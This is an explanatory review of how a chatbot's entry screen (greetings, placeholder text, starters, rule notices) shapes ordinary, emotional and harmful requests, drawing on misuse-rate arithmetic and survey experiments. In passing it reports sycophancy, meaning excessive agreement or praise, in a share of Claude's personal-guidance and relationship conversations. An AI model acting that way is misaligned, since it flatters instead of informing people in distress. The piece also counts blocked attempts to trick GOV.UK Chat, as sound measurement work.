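# How the Entry Screen of a Chatbot Affects What Users Ask, Including Harmful and Emotional Requests

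## What a user sees before typing, and how misuse is counted

A chatbot's entry screen is everything the chatbot shows before a user sends the first message. It usually has a greeting, an empty text box with a grey hint inside it and a few example questions. It may also include a name, a picture, some buttons and a notice. Designers add these elements mostly to help new users get started, but users read them just before deciding what to ask, so a change of wording might change their requests. Some requests matter much more than others, including those from the few users who want help with something dangerous and the many more who want to talk about a breakup or a bad night. Researchers have fairly direct evidence that entry screens change ordinary requests, but much less evidence about their effect on misuse.

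The organisation that offers a chatbot to users, called the deployer, chooses the entry screen, whether or not it built the underlying model. For example, GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for questions about British government services, runs on Anthropic's Claude models, but its deployer is the Government Digital Service, which reported on its trials in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

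### The parts of an entry screen

The greeting is the chatbot's opening line, such as "Hello, what can I help you with?" In older guidance, Google told designers building on its Assistant to greet users briefly and then set expectations. Its example was a guessing game that opens with "I'm thinking of a number…", which most people understand without further explanation.

Placeholder text is the grey hint inside the empty box, which disappears when the user types. *User input*, a page in Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape design system, describes this text as optional and meant to suggest an action. "Ask anything" is a common hint. A shop might prefer "Ask about your order", which suggests a much narrower set of requests.

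A starter is a ready-made first request that the user can click. Microsoft's specification for custom agents inside Microsoft 365 Copilot allows up to twelve per agent and gives the example "What open repairs are assigned to me?" Most products show fewer, usually three to five according to *Suggestions*, an entry in Shape of AI's catalogue of interface patterns. Some starters are the same for everyone, while others depend on the document the user has open or on information the system has gathered about the user. *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised system built by a team at ByteDance. In its example, a user whose earlier sessions covered anime wallpapers and a cosplay tutorial received the starter "Which One Piece character is beginner-friendly to cosplay?"

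A chatbot's name and avatar, such as "Repairs agent" with a spanner icon, give the user an idea of what kind of thing they are talking to. GOV.UK Chat began with an avatar and an emoji in its welcome message, and Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the designers wanted the tool to look informal and experimental. They avoided pictures of robots and magic, which they thought obscured how the technology works. Users told them that yellow felt friendly and that the crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy. These findings concern users' impressions and don't show that anyone asked different questions as a result. The avatar has since been removed from the chatbot's messages in the phone app because it took up space, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

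Mode buttons, such as "Study", let the user pick a way of working before asking anything. In ChatGPT, switching to study mode also brings up an offer to make a quiz, according to Shape of AI. Microsoft lets builders choose "Auto", "Quick response" or "Think deeper" as the default, and users can override the default.

A rule notice states what the service forbids, for instance "Do not use this assistant to harass anyone". Many notices on entry screens concern something else. A screenshot of the chatbot Hugging Chat in Microsoft's *Writing and editing* shows the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" alongside a choice of models, some example prompts and the text box. The GOV.UK app's three introductory screens cover the tool's purpose and scope, the chance of mistakes and the use of conversation data. Microsoft's developer schema gives legal or compliance requirements as the reason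 for showing a disclaimer at the start. An accuracy notice does not state what the deployer forbids, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce harmful requests.

Users may also fail to take in a notice. The Government Digital Service first tried a short text on the start page, then a separate page headed "before you start", and found neither effective enough. It then switched to timed messages inside the chat, which let users choose "I understand" or "tell me more". After this change and some rewriting, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could contain errors. This was much higher than before, although the team had worded the earlier question slightly differently.

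Deployers usually also write instructions for the model, which are not part of the entry screen because users do not see them. If a deployer rewrites its starters and its instructions on the same day, nobody can tell which of the two changed the conversations.

Follow-up suggestions are ready-made next messages, or offers to continue, that appear after a reply. They prompt users during a conversation as starters do at the beginning. The WhatsApp chatbot in *WaLLM* (2025) generates six suggested questions per query. When a user asks for suggestions, two appear as buttons and a third button reveals the rest. Users can also browse lists of top-rated and recent questions from other people. In ChatGPT, an offer may be the last sentence of the answer, beginning "Want me to…". TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that turning off the setting for follow-up suggestions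 did not have the desired effect. An experiment that removes the starters but leaves such offers in place removes only part of the prompting.

### Ordinary, emotional and harmful requests

The request distribution is the share of all user requests that each topic or type makes up. The shares add up to 100%, so one can fall merely because another has grown.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of consumer messages in 2025 were "Asking", 40% "Doing" and 11% "Expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which tracks the same types up to September 2026, defines Asking as seeking information or clarification, Doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and Expressing as conveying views or feelings without seeking information or action.

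An emotional request is one about the user's own feelings, relationships or distress, and it doesn't fit neatly into any one of those types. "I can't stop thinking about her" would count as Expressing, but "How do I tell my mother I'm getting divorced?" would count as Asking. Estimates of how common emotional requests are therefore depend heavily on the definition. According to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post on the ChatGPT usage data, relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the figure is roughly 6% of conversations, but for a broader category that covers people asking what they should do in their personal lives. Over a third of that guidance concerned careers or personal finance, and 12% concerned relationships, which is about 0.7% of all the conversations in the sample. Claude's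 users are also not a representative group.

A harmful request asks for help with something that the service forbids because it would hurt someone. What counts as harmful depends on the deployer's rules, so a request may be harmful on one service and acceptable on another. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives as examples instructions for self-harm and advice that helps a user carry out a violent act. Under the Spec, a model should generally follow users' instructions, but for certain categories of request it must refuse or answer only within safe limits.

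Topic alone does not separate emotional requests from harmful ones. Many deployers want their chatbot to support a user who writes about a breakup. A user who asks how to get into a former partner's phone unnoticed may be just as upset, but is asking for help with something that would hurt another person. The hardest case is a user in despair who asks for a method of suicide, because the request is both emotional and harmful. Whether it counts as misuse depends on the reply, and it does not count if the system withholds the method and offers support.

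Deployers take the same view of distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes ChatGPT as a possible supportive space for people to process their feelings, and more than 170 clinicians helped to improve its replies. When such conversations go wrong, the problem is mostly in the chatbot's answers. Anthropic, for example, found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. These failures can do real damage, and a deployer should count them, but separately from misuse. If a starter such as "Talk through your day" brings in more lonely people, the effect depends on how well the chatbot answers them. Counting their messages as misuse would make a welcome change look like a safety problem.

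### Counting misuse

The number of cases of misuse is the product of three terms:

misuse count = N × h × a

Here N is the number of requests, h is the harmful-request rate (the share of requests that are harmful), and a is the share of harmful requests that the system helps with. The misuse rate is h × a, the share of all requests that are harmful and that the system helps with.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 4,000 (0.4%) are harmful, and the system helps with 400 (10%) of those. Those 400 cases of misuse give a misuse rate of 0.040%. The deployer then adds starters, and users click them to send 500,000 extra requests, all harmless. There are still 4,000 harmful requests and 400 cases of misuse, but the misuse rate falls by a third, to 0.027%, because the total number of requests has grown and not because the starters prevented any misuse. The table compares this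 with three other invented outcomes from the same starting point.

| Effect of the new entry screen | N | Harmful requests | h | a | Cases of misuse | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.40% | 10% | 400 | 0.040% |
| Starters add 500,000 harmless requests | 1,500,000 | 4,000 | 0.27% | 10% | 400 | 0.027% |
| A stern notice puts off 200,000 harmless requests | 800,000 | 4,000 | 0.50% | 10% | 400 | 0.050% |
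| A notice stops 1,000 harmful requests of all kinds | 999,000 | 3,000 | 0.30% | 10% | 300 | 0.030% |
| A notice stops 1,000 harmful requests that the system would have refused | 999,000 | 3,000 | 0.30% | 13.3% | 400 | 0.040% |

The last row is the easiest for a deployer to misread as success. The number of cases is unchanged even though harmful requests have fallen by a quarter, because the people who gave up were idle testers and the determined ones carried on. As a result, a rose as h fell.

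Entry screens can change N. Zheng and colleagues report that roughly 20% of users opened ByteDance's product and left without starting a conversation. In a live test lasting more than a month, their personalised starters raised the share of active users who started one by a relative 0.127%. The gain is small, but the comparison version already had starters, so the test did not measure the effect of adding starters to a bare screen. The prompt used to generate the system's training examples excluded medical topics and anything sensitive, negative or invasive. Starters written under rules like these will add almost only harmless requests, which causes the dilution described in the second row of the table.

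An entry screen could change h by affecting how many harmful requests people make. A rule notice might discourage some, and a name or greeting that suggests anything goes might encourage others. The screen has less effect on a, because the model and its safeguards largely determine which requests get answered. Still, a mode button may send the request to a different model or setting, and a starter that users edit may change how they word their request.

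An entry screen can change who uses a chatbot as well as what they do there. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that the name and description of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for some purpose, appear in store listings before anyone opens it. Screenshots and word of mouth presumably give people a similar preview of other products. Suppose a small group of users sends 1% of all requests, and 20% of its requests are harmful, compared with 0.2% of everyone else's. Then h is about 0.4%. If a mischievous name doubles the group's share of requests to 2%, h rises to about 0.6% although no individual has changed behaviour. An entry screen that puts such users off can lower h in the same way, but they may misuse a rival service instead.

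Chatbots have different users, and those users change over time. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that 80% of ChatGPT's users were men at its launch in 2022 and that most are now women. It also reports that programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, though this comparison exaggerates the gap because only the Claude figure is limited to work. Neither fact shows that an entry screen attracted any users, but because users differ between products, a difference in their requests can't safely be attributed to the entry screens.

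Real counts are harder to interpret than those in the table. In the two GOV.UK Chat pilots, people asked 26,508 questions, and the Government Digital Service recorded 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful answer, all of which its safeguards blocked. Putting these counts into the formula gives h of about 1.9%, a of zero and no misuse. But an attempt to trick the system is not always a harmful request, since someone may use a trick to get a rude poem, and a harmful request may be made in plain words without any trick. Both h and a also leave out any attempts the team failed to detect.

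The term a also depends on a judgement about what counts as helping. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a training method called safe completions, in which the model may give a partial or high-level answer in place of unsafe detail. A deployer has to decide whether such an answer counts as help, and apply the same rule to both entry screens when comparing them. One message is not always enough to judge by, since OpenAI notes in a post on recognising context that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

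The measured rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Because these events are so rare, small classifier errors can also hide a real change.

Studies of entry screens need to test whether changing the screen affects the ordinary requests people make, the number or kind of emotional requests, and both the number of harmful requests and their share of the total.

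## Theory: why an entry screen might change requests

When a chatbot opens on an empty text box, with no greeting, placeholder text or starters, a new user can learn almost nothing from the screen about what the system can do or what the deployer wants people to use it for. Adding a few words might change what people ask because the words show them what is possible, hint at what the deployer wants, or help them phrase a request they didn't know how to make. Each explanation has its own literature, most of it older than chatbots and almost none of it about harmful requests.

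### What the box makes possible and what it shows

The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. *The Theory of Affordances*, his 1979 book chapter, gives the example of a surface that is level, flat, wide and rigid enough to support a particular animal. If the surface is also knee-high, a person can sit on it, but that height is different for a child and an adult. An affordance is therefore a relation between an object and a user. It does not depend on what the user currently needs, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to post.

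Under Gibson's definition, the blank box already has many affordances. Anyone who can type can use it to ask for a recipe, confess something or request help with blackmail, whether or not they have thought of doing so. A starter adds little except that clicking is easier than typing, so the definition alone gives no strong reason to expect starters to change requests.

*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) separates an affordance from the information people have about it, which gives a better reason to expect an entry screen to change requests. People can see a perceptible affordance, but they have to work out a hidden one from other evidence. A false affordance is an action that looks possible but isn't, such as pulling open a locked door. With a blank text box, typing is a perceptible affordance, but nearly everything the model can do with the text is hidden. The box may also falsely suggest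 that the system can look up live traffic. A starter prompt makes one of the hidden affordances perceptible.

Gaver also described sequential affordances, where one action reveals the next, as when someone grasps a door handle and feels that it turns. Chatbot users can similarly learn from a reply what else they can ask. If they do, the entry screen should affect their first message more than later ones.

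Donald Norman, who brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988, later objected that designers misused it. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) wrote that designers who drew a button claimed to have added an affordance, although users could already click anywhere on the screen. The drawing only communicates, and it works only if users know the convention. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) calls such a cue a signifier, meaning any perceivable sign that communicates appropriate behaviour. Placeholder text, starters and rule notices are all signifiers.

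Signifiers can be accidental. Norman shows a flat-topped wall in a Korean design department where people leave empty drink containers. Once one person has left a container, others take it as a sign that they may do the same. The lists of other people's questions in the WhatsApp chatbot WaLLM could similarly lead users to think they may ask questions like those, good or bad. Even an absence can be a signifier. In *Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman's 2008 column for ACM Interactions, a late traveller infers from an empty platform that the train has probably gone. Users may also draw conclusions from an empty chat box, but the theory doesn't predict whether they will decide that anything is welcome or that the chatbot isn't for them.

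Norman distinguishes physical constraints, which make an action impossible, from cultural ones, which people can ignore. A rule notice is a cultural constraint because it doesn't change what the model will answer. One of Norman's examples is a row of upright pipes that appeared to block a park road. The pipes were rubber, and he saw a park vehicle drive straight over them. If the model answers harmful requests anyway, a notice would similarly stop people who believe it but not those who have already tried such a request.

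Signifiers also differ in how strongly they influence what people do. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) uses six verbs to describe the effects of artefacts on people, who may find that an artefact requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. Jenny Davis had defined four of these verbs in a 2015 post on The Society Pages. People can easily get around a request, but they must meet a demand to use the artefact. An artefact encourages an action by making it easier and more appealing than the alternatives, and allows an action by permitting it without favouring or discouraging it. Davis's example of encouragement was Facebook's status box, whose prompt, "What's on your mind?", is very similar to placeholder text in a chatbot.

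On this scale, the blank chat box demands some text, refuses an empty message and allows almost anything else. It doesn't request or encourage any particular topic, and it discourages long messages only because they take effort to write. The hint "Ask about your order" would add a request. One-click starters would add encouragement, so they should have more effect than a hint, which still leaves the user to type. A rule notice discourages certain messages, but only the model or a filter can refuse them.

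The same cue can affect some people more than others. Davis told Laddapong (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that the framework also covers for whom and under what circumstances a technology affords something. The conditions are perception, dexterity, and cultural and institutional legitimacy, which roughly mean whether people notice the option, have the skill to use it and regard it as acceptable. Legitimacy probably matters most for emotional requests. Someone may know that a chatbot will accept a message about loneliness and still feel silly sending one. A starter such as "Talk through your day" could remove that embarrassment even if the user learns nothing new from it about what the system can do.

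### Reading an example as a hint about what is wanted

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people understand more than a speaker literally says. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, a linguistics thesis (Okada, 2024), summarises Grice's Cooperative Principle: listeners assume that what a speaker says contributes to a shared purpose. Under Grice's four maxims, people expect each other to say enough but not too much (quantity), to be truthful (quality), to be relevant (relation) and to be clear (manner). If a guest says "It's cold in here" and the host shuts the window, the host has assumed that the remark was relevant and worked out what the guest wanted.

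The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this reasoning to questionnaires. Someone filling in a form can't ask the researcher what a question means, so they look for clues in the rest of the form, including its examples and answer options. They assume the researcher included these for a reason. Survey experiments have tested this idea directly, though not on chatbots.

If the blank box also shows Microsoft's example starter, "What open repairs are assigned to me?", a user who reasons cooperatively assumes that the deployer chose it as a typical request. They conclude that the service is for repairs and that questions should be short and factual. They may then reword their own request to match, or decide that a question about holiday pay doesn't belong there.

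That last step separates this account from affordance theory. If starters only reveal what is possible, people should ask more about the listed topics but have no particular reason to ask less about others. Requests on unlisted topics should fall if people also treat starters as hints about what is wanted. An experimenter would need to compare the number of requests per visitor as well as each topic's share, because an unlisted topic's share can fall simply because requests on listed topics rise.

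The inference also depends on users believing that somebody chose the examples. Users who think software picked them at random should give them less weight. Users may take personalised starters, like those in the ByteDance system, as guesses about themselves rather than as signs of what the deployer wants.

People bring some conversational habits to chatbots. Okada found that users often greeted and thanked the system, and some replied "no worries" when it apologised. Her review also mentions an experiment by Pearson and colleagues (2006), in which participants used simpler language after a "basic" start-up screen and more sophisticated language after a "professional" one. This is evidence that an opening screen can change how people phrase things, but not that it can change what they ask for.

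Under cooperative inference, a rule notice could either reduce or increase the requests it prohibits. "Do not use this assistant to harass anyone" shows that the deployer disapproves of harassment. But a reader may also conclude that the system would help with harassment if asked, since there is little point in forbidding something it can't do. Researchers testing this account must specify in advance which conclusion they expect users to draw, because otherwise it can explain any result.

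### Not knowing what to ask for

Norman described two difficulties people have with machines: the gulf of execution, when they can't work out how to do what they want, and the gulf of evaluation, when they can't interpret the result. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models create a third, the gulf of envisioning. This is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it.

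The "gulf of envisioning" described by Subramonyam and colleagues has three parts. The capability gap is not knowing how to set up a task so that the model can do it. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. The intentionality gap is not having a clear enough idea of the desired result to judge the response. They give the example of a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor". A better prompt would say that Taylor is a friend who is retiring and ask for a five-minute speech with a joke. To write that prompt, the user has to partly plan the toast, and many people will skip the effort.

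Subramonyam and colleagues judged that the example prompts on ChatGPT's landing page at the time began to narrow the capability gap but were too general to help anyone plan a task. They combined theory with an analysis of existing tools and did not test whether different examples led users to write different prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf as a core design challenge.

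Okada's thesis illustrates the difficulty with 58 conversations, collected from 45 people between October 2023 and March 2024 on a simple chat page that ran GPT-3.5. The participants already used chatbots but did not work or study in computer science or AI. In 26% of conversations the user asked an identity question, such as "What can you do?" In 22% the user made a pre-request, checking whether the system could do something before asking for it. One person asked "Do you know anything about knitting?" and then asked about intermediate techniques. In 14% the user quizzed the system, often on something trivial or already familiar, such as the Spanish for "hello".

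Okada counted nine such strategies, including rephrasing a request and giving feedback, and 72% of the conversations contained at least one. The figure was 21% in a sample of 58 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site used mostly by hobbyists and researchers to compare models. That sample had no identity questions or pre-requests.

Experience probably explains part of the gap, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. Chatbot Arena users came to rank two models, and their conversations averaged about two turns, compared with ten in Okada's data, so any strategy had fewer chances to appear. Okada also built her categories from her own transcripts. She acknowledges that her consent form, which warned participants about misinformation, may have made them think harder about what the system was. Users have had years of practice since then, so the percentages may be lower now.

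Okada's findings suggest that the number of users who ask what the system can do would be a useful measure for comparing entry screens, though she did not compare any herself. Fewer users should need to ask if the screen already explains this. Users can also be unsure what the system can do in emotional conversations. One participant wrote about their mental health, then asked whether the system could respond in a more empathetic and almost human way.

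### What each account predicts

| Account | Starters | Placeholder text | Rule notices | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances and signifiers | More requests for the functions shown, especially unfamiliar ones | Same direction as starters, but weaker | Fewer harmful requests from people who believe the notice | Users notice a starter for an unfamiliar function but request it no more often than users of a blank box |
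| Cooperative inference | More requests that resemble the examples, and fewer on unlisted topics | A narrow hint narrows the topics | Fewer harmful requests if users infer disapproval, more if they infer that the system would help | Examples work just as well when users believe that software picked them at random |
| Gulf of envisioning | Fewer identity questions and pre-requests, and more detailed tasks, mostly from novices | "Ask anything" does little, while a hint that names a task helps | Little change, because a notice doesn't help people form a request | Novices shown clear, specific starters ask just as many identity questions and write equally vague requests |

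All three accounts predict that a starter about recipes will bring in more requests about recipes, so that result can't show which of them is right. It might not support any of them, because people may click a starter just to save typing. Researchers can partly rule this out by counting typed requests separately. If more of the typed requests are also about recipes, saving typing can't be the whole explanation.

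The predictions about harmful requests are the most speculative, because they extend the theories well beyond the cases their authors considered. Okada's data contain a small hint that being watched may deter such requests. The Chatbot Arena sample included two overtly racist queries and a request for sexual roleplay, while her own transcripts included none. She suggests that her participants may have censored themselves because they knew she would read the transcripts, though the two groups may also have been different kinds of people. If being watched was the reason, a notice that staff review conversations might deter more people than one that only states a rule.

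### People who already know what they want

The main objection is that most people open a chatbot to do something in particular, and will do it whatever the screen shows. The psychologist Kurt Koffka argued similarly in 1935 that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the affordance, the possibility of posting a letter, is always there, but he accepted that whether people attend to it depends on their needs. Similarly, someone who came to fix a spreadsheet formula will probably ignore a conversation starter about recipes.

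This leads to a prediction about who changes their requests. Let u be the share of users who arrive undecided, d the change that a cue causes among them, and f the change among people with a fixed purpose. Then

overall change = u × d + (1 − u) × f

If the objection is right, f is close to zero and the overall change is roughly u × d. Suppose a starter raises the share of undecided users who ask about recipes by 20 percentage points. If 30% of users are undecided, the overall rise is 6 points, but if only 5% are, it is 1 point. A starter could therefore have a large effect in a laboratory, where recruited participants may have no purpose of their own, and a very small effect in a live product.

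For the same reason, a rule notice can have only a limited effect on misuse. Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests would arrive without a notice, 200 from people who are idly curious and 800 from people determined to get an answer. A notice that stops half of the curious requests and none of the determined ones prevents 100 requests, or 10%. Actual misuse may fall by less than 10%, as in the earlier example of the idle testers.

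The objection is weaker where people know what they want but not how or whether to ask for it. The person writing Taylor's toast has a fixed purpose, but a good example could still change how much detail they give. Someone with an emotional request may know exactly what is troubling them but be undecided about telling a machine, and a cue could influence whether they do.

The claim that cues move undecided users most has little direct support yet. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that people with less developed intentions may fixate more on the model's first output, but this is a conjecture about replies, not entry screens. A proper test would record what people plan to ask well before showing them different screens at random, because asking just beforehand could help them make up their minds. The claim would fail if people with a definite plan changed topic as often as those without one.

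## Survey experiments on answer boxes, examples and listed options

For decades, survey researchers have varied the words and layout around empty answer spaces and randomly assigned people to the different versions. Schuman and Presser (2006), in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, archived data from over 200 such experiments in 34 surveys. These groups differ only by chance, unlike the users of two rival chatbots, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the form.

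### Choosing between options and writing an answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers or choices caused by how a question or task is presented. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

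Those students only had to pick one of two programmes. Someone facing an empty chat box has to think of a request, decide whether it belongs there and put it into words. Survey researchers similarly distinguish closed questions, which list possible answers, from open questions, which don't (Züll, 2016, *Open-Ended Questions*). *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that open questions take more time and effort, particularly on a phone, while the selection and order of listed answers can sway people who answer closed ones. A framing effect on choices between programmes therefore doesn't establish that a new greeting would change what people write.

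Better evidence for that comes from changing the wording of open questions, which list no answers. American pollsters have long asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Yeager, Larson and colleagues compared this with a question about the most serious problem the world will face in the future if nothing is done to stop it. ScienceBlog reports that 54% of people answered the traditional question with economic issues and 2% with the environment. With the new wording, 16% named the economy and 21% named global warming or the environment.

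Wording alone produced this large change in topic, but the two questions mean different things, so it isn't a framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. A person can consistently think that unemployment is the country's biggest problem today and that global warming is the world's biggest in the long run. The nearest equivalent on an entry screen would be replacing "Ask anything" with "Ask about your order", which also changes what the user is invited to do. Replacing "Ask anything" with "What's on your mind?" is a subtler change, and the poll gives less reason to expect a large effect from it.

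Many wording changes have little effect. Of 144 tests of wording and question order in surveys about climate change, 31 (22%) gave statistically significant results. This share fell to between 7% and 9% after correction for the number of tests, and the effects were usually small.

### Four rare problems on a list

Adding a list of answers can have a much bigger effect. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, Schuman and Scott (1987) asked one random group of Americans the traditional open question about the country's most important problem. The other group heard the same question followed by four problems that people rarely named on their own: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The interviewer then told them they could name a different problem if they preferred.

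| Answer | Open question (171 people) | Four problems listed (178 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1.2% | 32.0% |
| Pollution | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Legalised abortion | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Energy shortage | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| All four together | 2.4% | 60.0% |
| Any other problem | 93.0% | 39.3% |
| Don't know | 4.7% | 0.6% |

The groups were small, but chance could account for only about 8 points of the 58-point difference. Almost four in ten people did name something else when invited to, but the invitation didn't cancel the effect of the list. *Survey Research*, a review of the field (Krosnick, 1999), describes the same general tendency. Respondents mostly pick from the answers offered, even when the best one is missing and the researcher would be happy to hear it.

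Schuman and Presser's book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* reports a similar result for a question about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of options, 61.5% of respondents chose it, but only 4.6% gave that answer when they had to respond in their own words.

Of the four listed problems, schools gained about 31 points and the energy shortage under 6, so people were not simply picking at random. Many probably cared about schools but hadn't thought of them as a national problem until they heard the list. Some may have assumed that the researchers wanted one of the four, as cooperative inference would predict, and others may have taken the easiest way to answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

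It also can't show how much a list reduces interest in other topics. Each person gave one answer, so every extra answer about schools had to replace another answer or a "don't know". Chatbot users can click a starter and still ask what they came to ask, so requests on other topics won't necessarily fall.

### Examples that remind people and examples that narrow their answers

Many open questions include a few examples without asking people to choose one. *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* (Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of such examples in questions about food. People who saw examples of foods in a category, such as dairy or vegetables, reported eating more servings than people who saw none. Respondents also reported eating more when the examples were commonly eaten foods than when they were rarely eaten ones, presumably because a reminder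 of something you never eat adds nothing to your total.

Atypical examples had more effect than typical ones. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that this is because people think of the typical foods anyway. Someone asked about poultry hardly needs to be reminded of chicken, but might forget the turkey in a sandwich. In a further experiment, people left some foods out of their answers to open questions but reported them when answering closed ones. They were less likely to leave out foods that were given as examples.

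If chatbot users behave similarly, a starter such as "Write an email" should add few requests, because most people already know a chatbot can do this. A starter for an obscure function should also add few, because few people need it. The largest increase should come from tasks that people often have but don't connect with a chatbot, such as checking a tenancy agreement. This is a guess, because the respondents in the study were recalling what they had eaten, not deciding what to ask for.

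Examples can also narrow what people think about. In *I Say, They Say*, Aizpurua, Park and colleagues (2021) asked 1,761 people in a telephone survey what else they were doing during the call. One group heard "watching TV or watching kids" as examples, another heard "walking or talking with someone else", and a third heard none. Examples made people more likely to mention the activities in them, but did not increase the average number of activities people reported. People who heard no examples more often mentioned other activities. Survey researchers call this the focusing hypothesis, the idea that examples draw attention to themselves and away from other possible answers.

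Examples may lead people to give more answers or only change which answers they give, depending on how hard the answers are to think of. *Using Examples to Increase Recall in Self-Administered Questionnaires* describes a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers predicted that examples of events that don't easily come to mind would improve recall, but that examples of obvious ones could reduce it. The results were broadly consistent with both predictions. The range of examples may also matter. In a German study of university applicants by Metzler and colleagues (2015), a wide range of examples led applicants to report more physical symptoms, more sources of information about college and more worries about studying there.

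A more recent experiment found only small effects. Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, asked 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the words "like Facebook and Twitter" in the question. In that group 28.7% had no confidence at all, compared with 23.7% of the others. The examples made no difference among people with university-level education, and most of the overall effect came from Slovenia.

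Respondents then ticked which of 15 platforms they had been thinking of. Nearly eight in ten ticked Facebook, whether or not the question mentioned it. Fewer people in the examples group ticked Snapchat (30.5% against 37.3%) or "other" (19.3% against 26.0%). The other 13 platforms showed no significant difference, and the total number ticked was about the same in both groups, so there is only weak evidence that the examples narrowed what people thought of.

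Examples can influence the form of an answer as well as its subject. Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald describe a US Census Bureau comparison of two versions of a question on ethnicity, one with examples such as "Colombian" and "Salvadoran" and one with only general terms. More people gave a specific nationality after seeing the specific examples. A detailed starter might similarly lead users to write more detailed requests on other topics, which would help close the instruction gap described by Subramonyam and colleagues. However, in a telephone study, Olson and colleagues (2019) found that examples did not reduce requests for clarification and made answers harder to classify.

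### Copying the features of an example

The food and multitasking surveys asked people to report facts about their own lives, but chatbot users often want something new, such as a story or a birthday plan. A set of psychology experiments is closer to this kind of request. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked students to draw as many new and different creatures for an imaginary planet as they could in 20 minutes. Before starting, some students looked for 90 seconds at three example creatures, all with four legs, two antennae and a tail, while the others sat quietly.

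In the first experiment, with 94 students, students in both groups drew about three creatures each. Averaged across students, the three features appeared 24% of the time for those who had seen the examples and 11% for those who had not. Tails were much more common among students who had seen the examples (37% against 15%), but the increase in four-legged creatures was small enough to be due to chance. When the same students invented toys, the average figures were 35% and 22%.

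The second experiment tested whether the effect wore off. Some students saw the creature examples 23 minutes before they needed them and did another task in between. They still copied the examples, and the effect was not significantly weaker. This is only modest evidence that copying lasts, because the two comparison groups for creatures had 11 and 14 members.

The third experiment tested whether students copied because they thought they were supposed to. The researchers told one group that ideas like the examples would be preferable, and another that such examples restrict creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible. With 20 students in each group, the average frequency of the features was:

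- 16% with no examples
- 25% with examples and no further instruction
- 33% with examples and an instruction to be different
- 44% with examples and an instruction to produce similar ideas

The increase from 16% to 33% was statistically significant, while the increase from 16% to 25% fell just short. Smith and colleagues concluded that people copied unintentionally, because the examples were fresh in their memory. This counts against cooperative inference as the whole explanation, since people who copy to please the researcher should stop when told not to copy. But the 44% figure shows that people also respond to hints about what is wanted. A line under a chatbot's starters inviting users to ask about anything else may therefore have less effect than its designers hope. Schuman and Scott's respondents had a similar invitation and mostly chose from the list.

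Experienced people may also copy from examples. Smith and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Jansson and Smith in which professional designers and engineering students copied features of an example, including unsuitable ones.

People can also pick up a theme from examples. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed students three creatures that all had fangs, spikes and weapons, and told them not to copy any aspect of the examples. These features still appeared more often in their drawings than in those of students who had seen no examples (9% against 1%, on the same kind of average). Horns, claws and armour, which also suggest hostility but were not in the examples, were more common too (12% against 3%). Of the 142 students who saw the hostile examples across three experiments, only four both mentioned hostility and could name at least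 one of the shared features.

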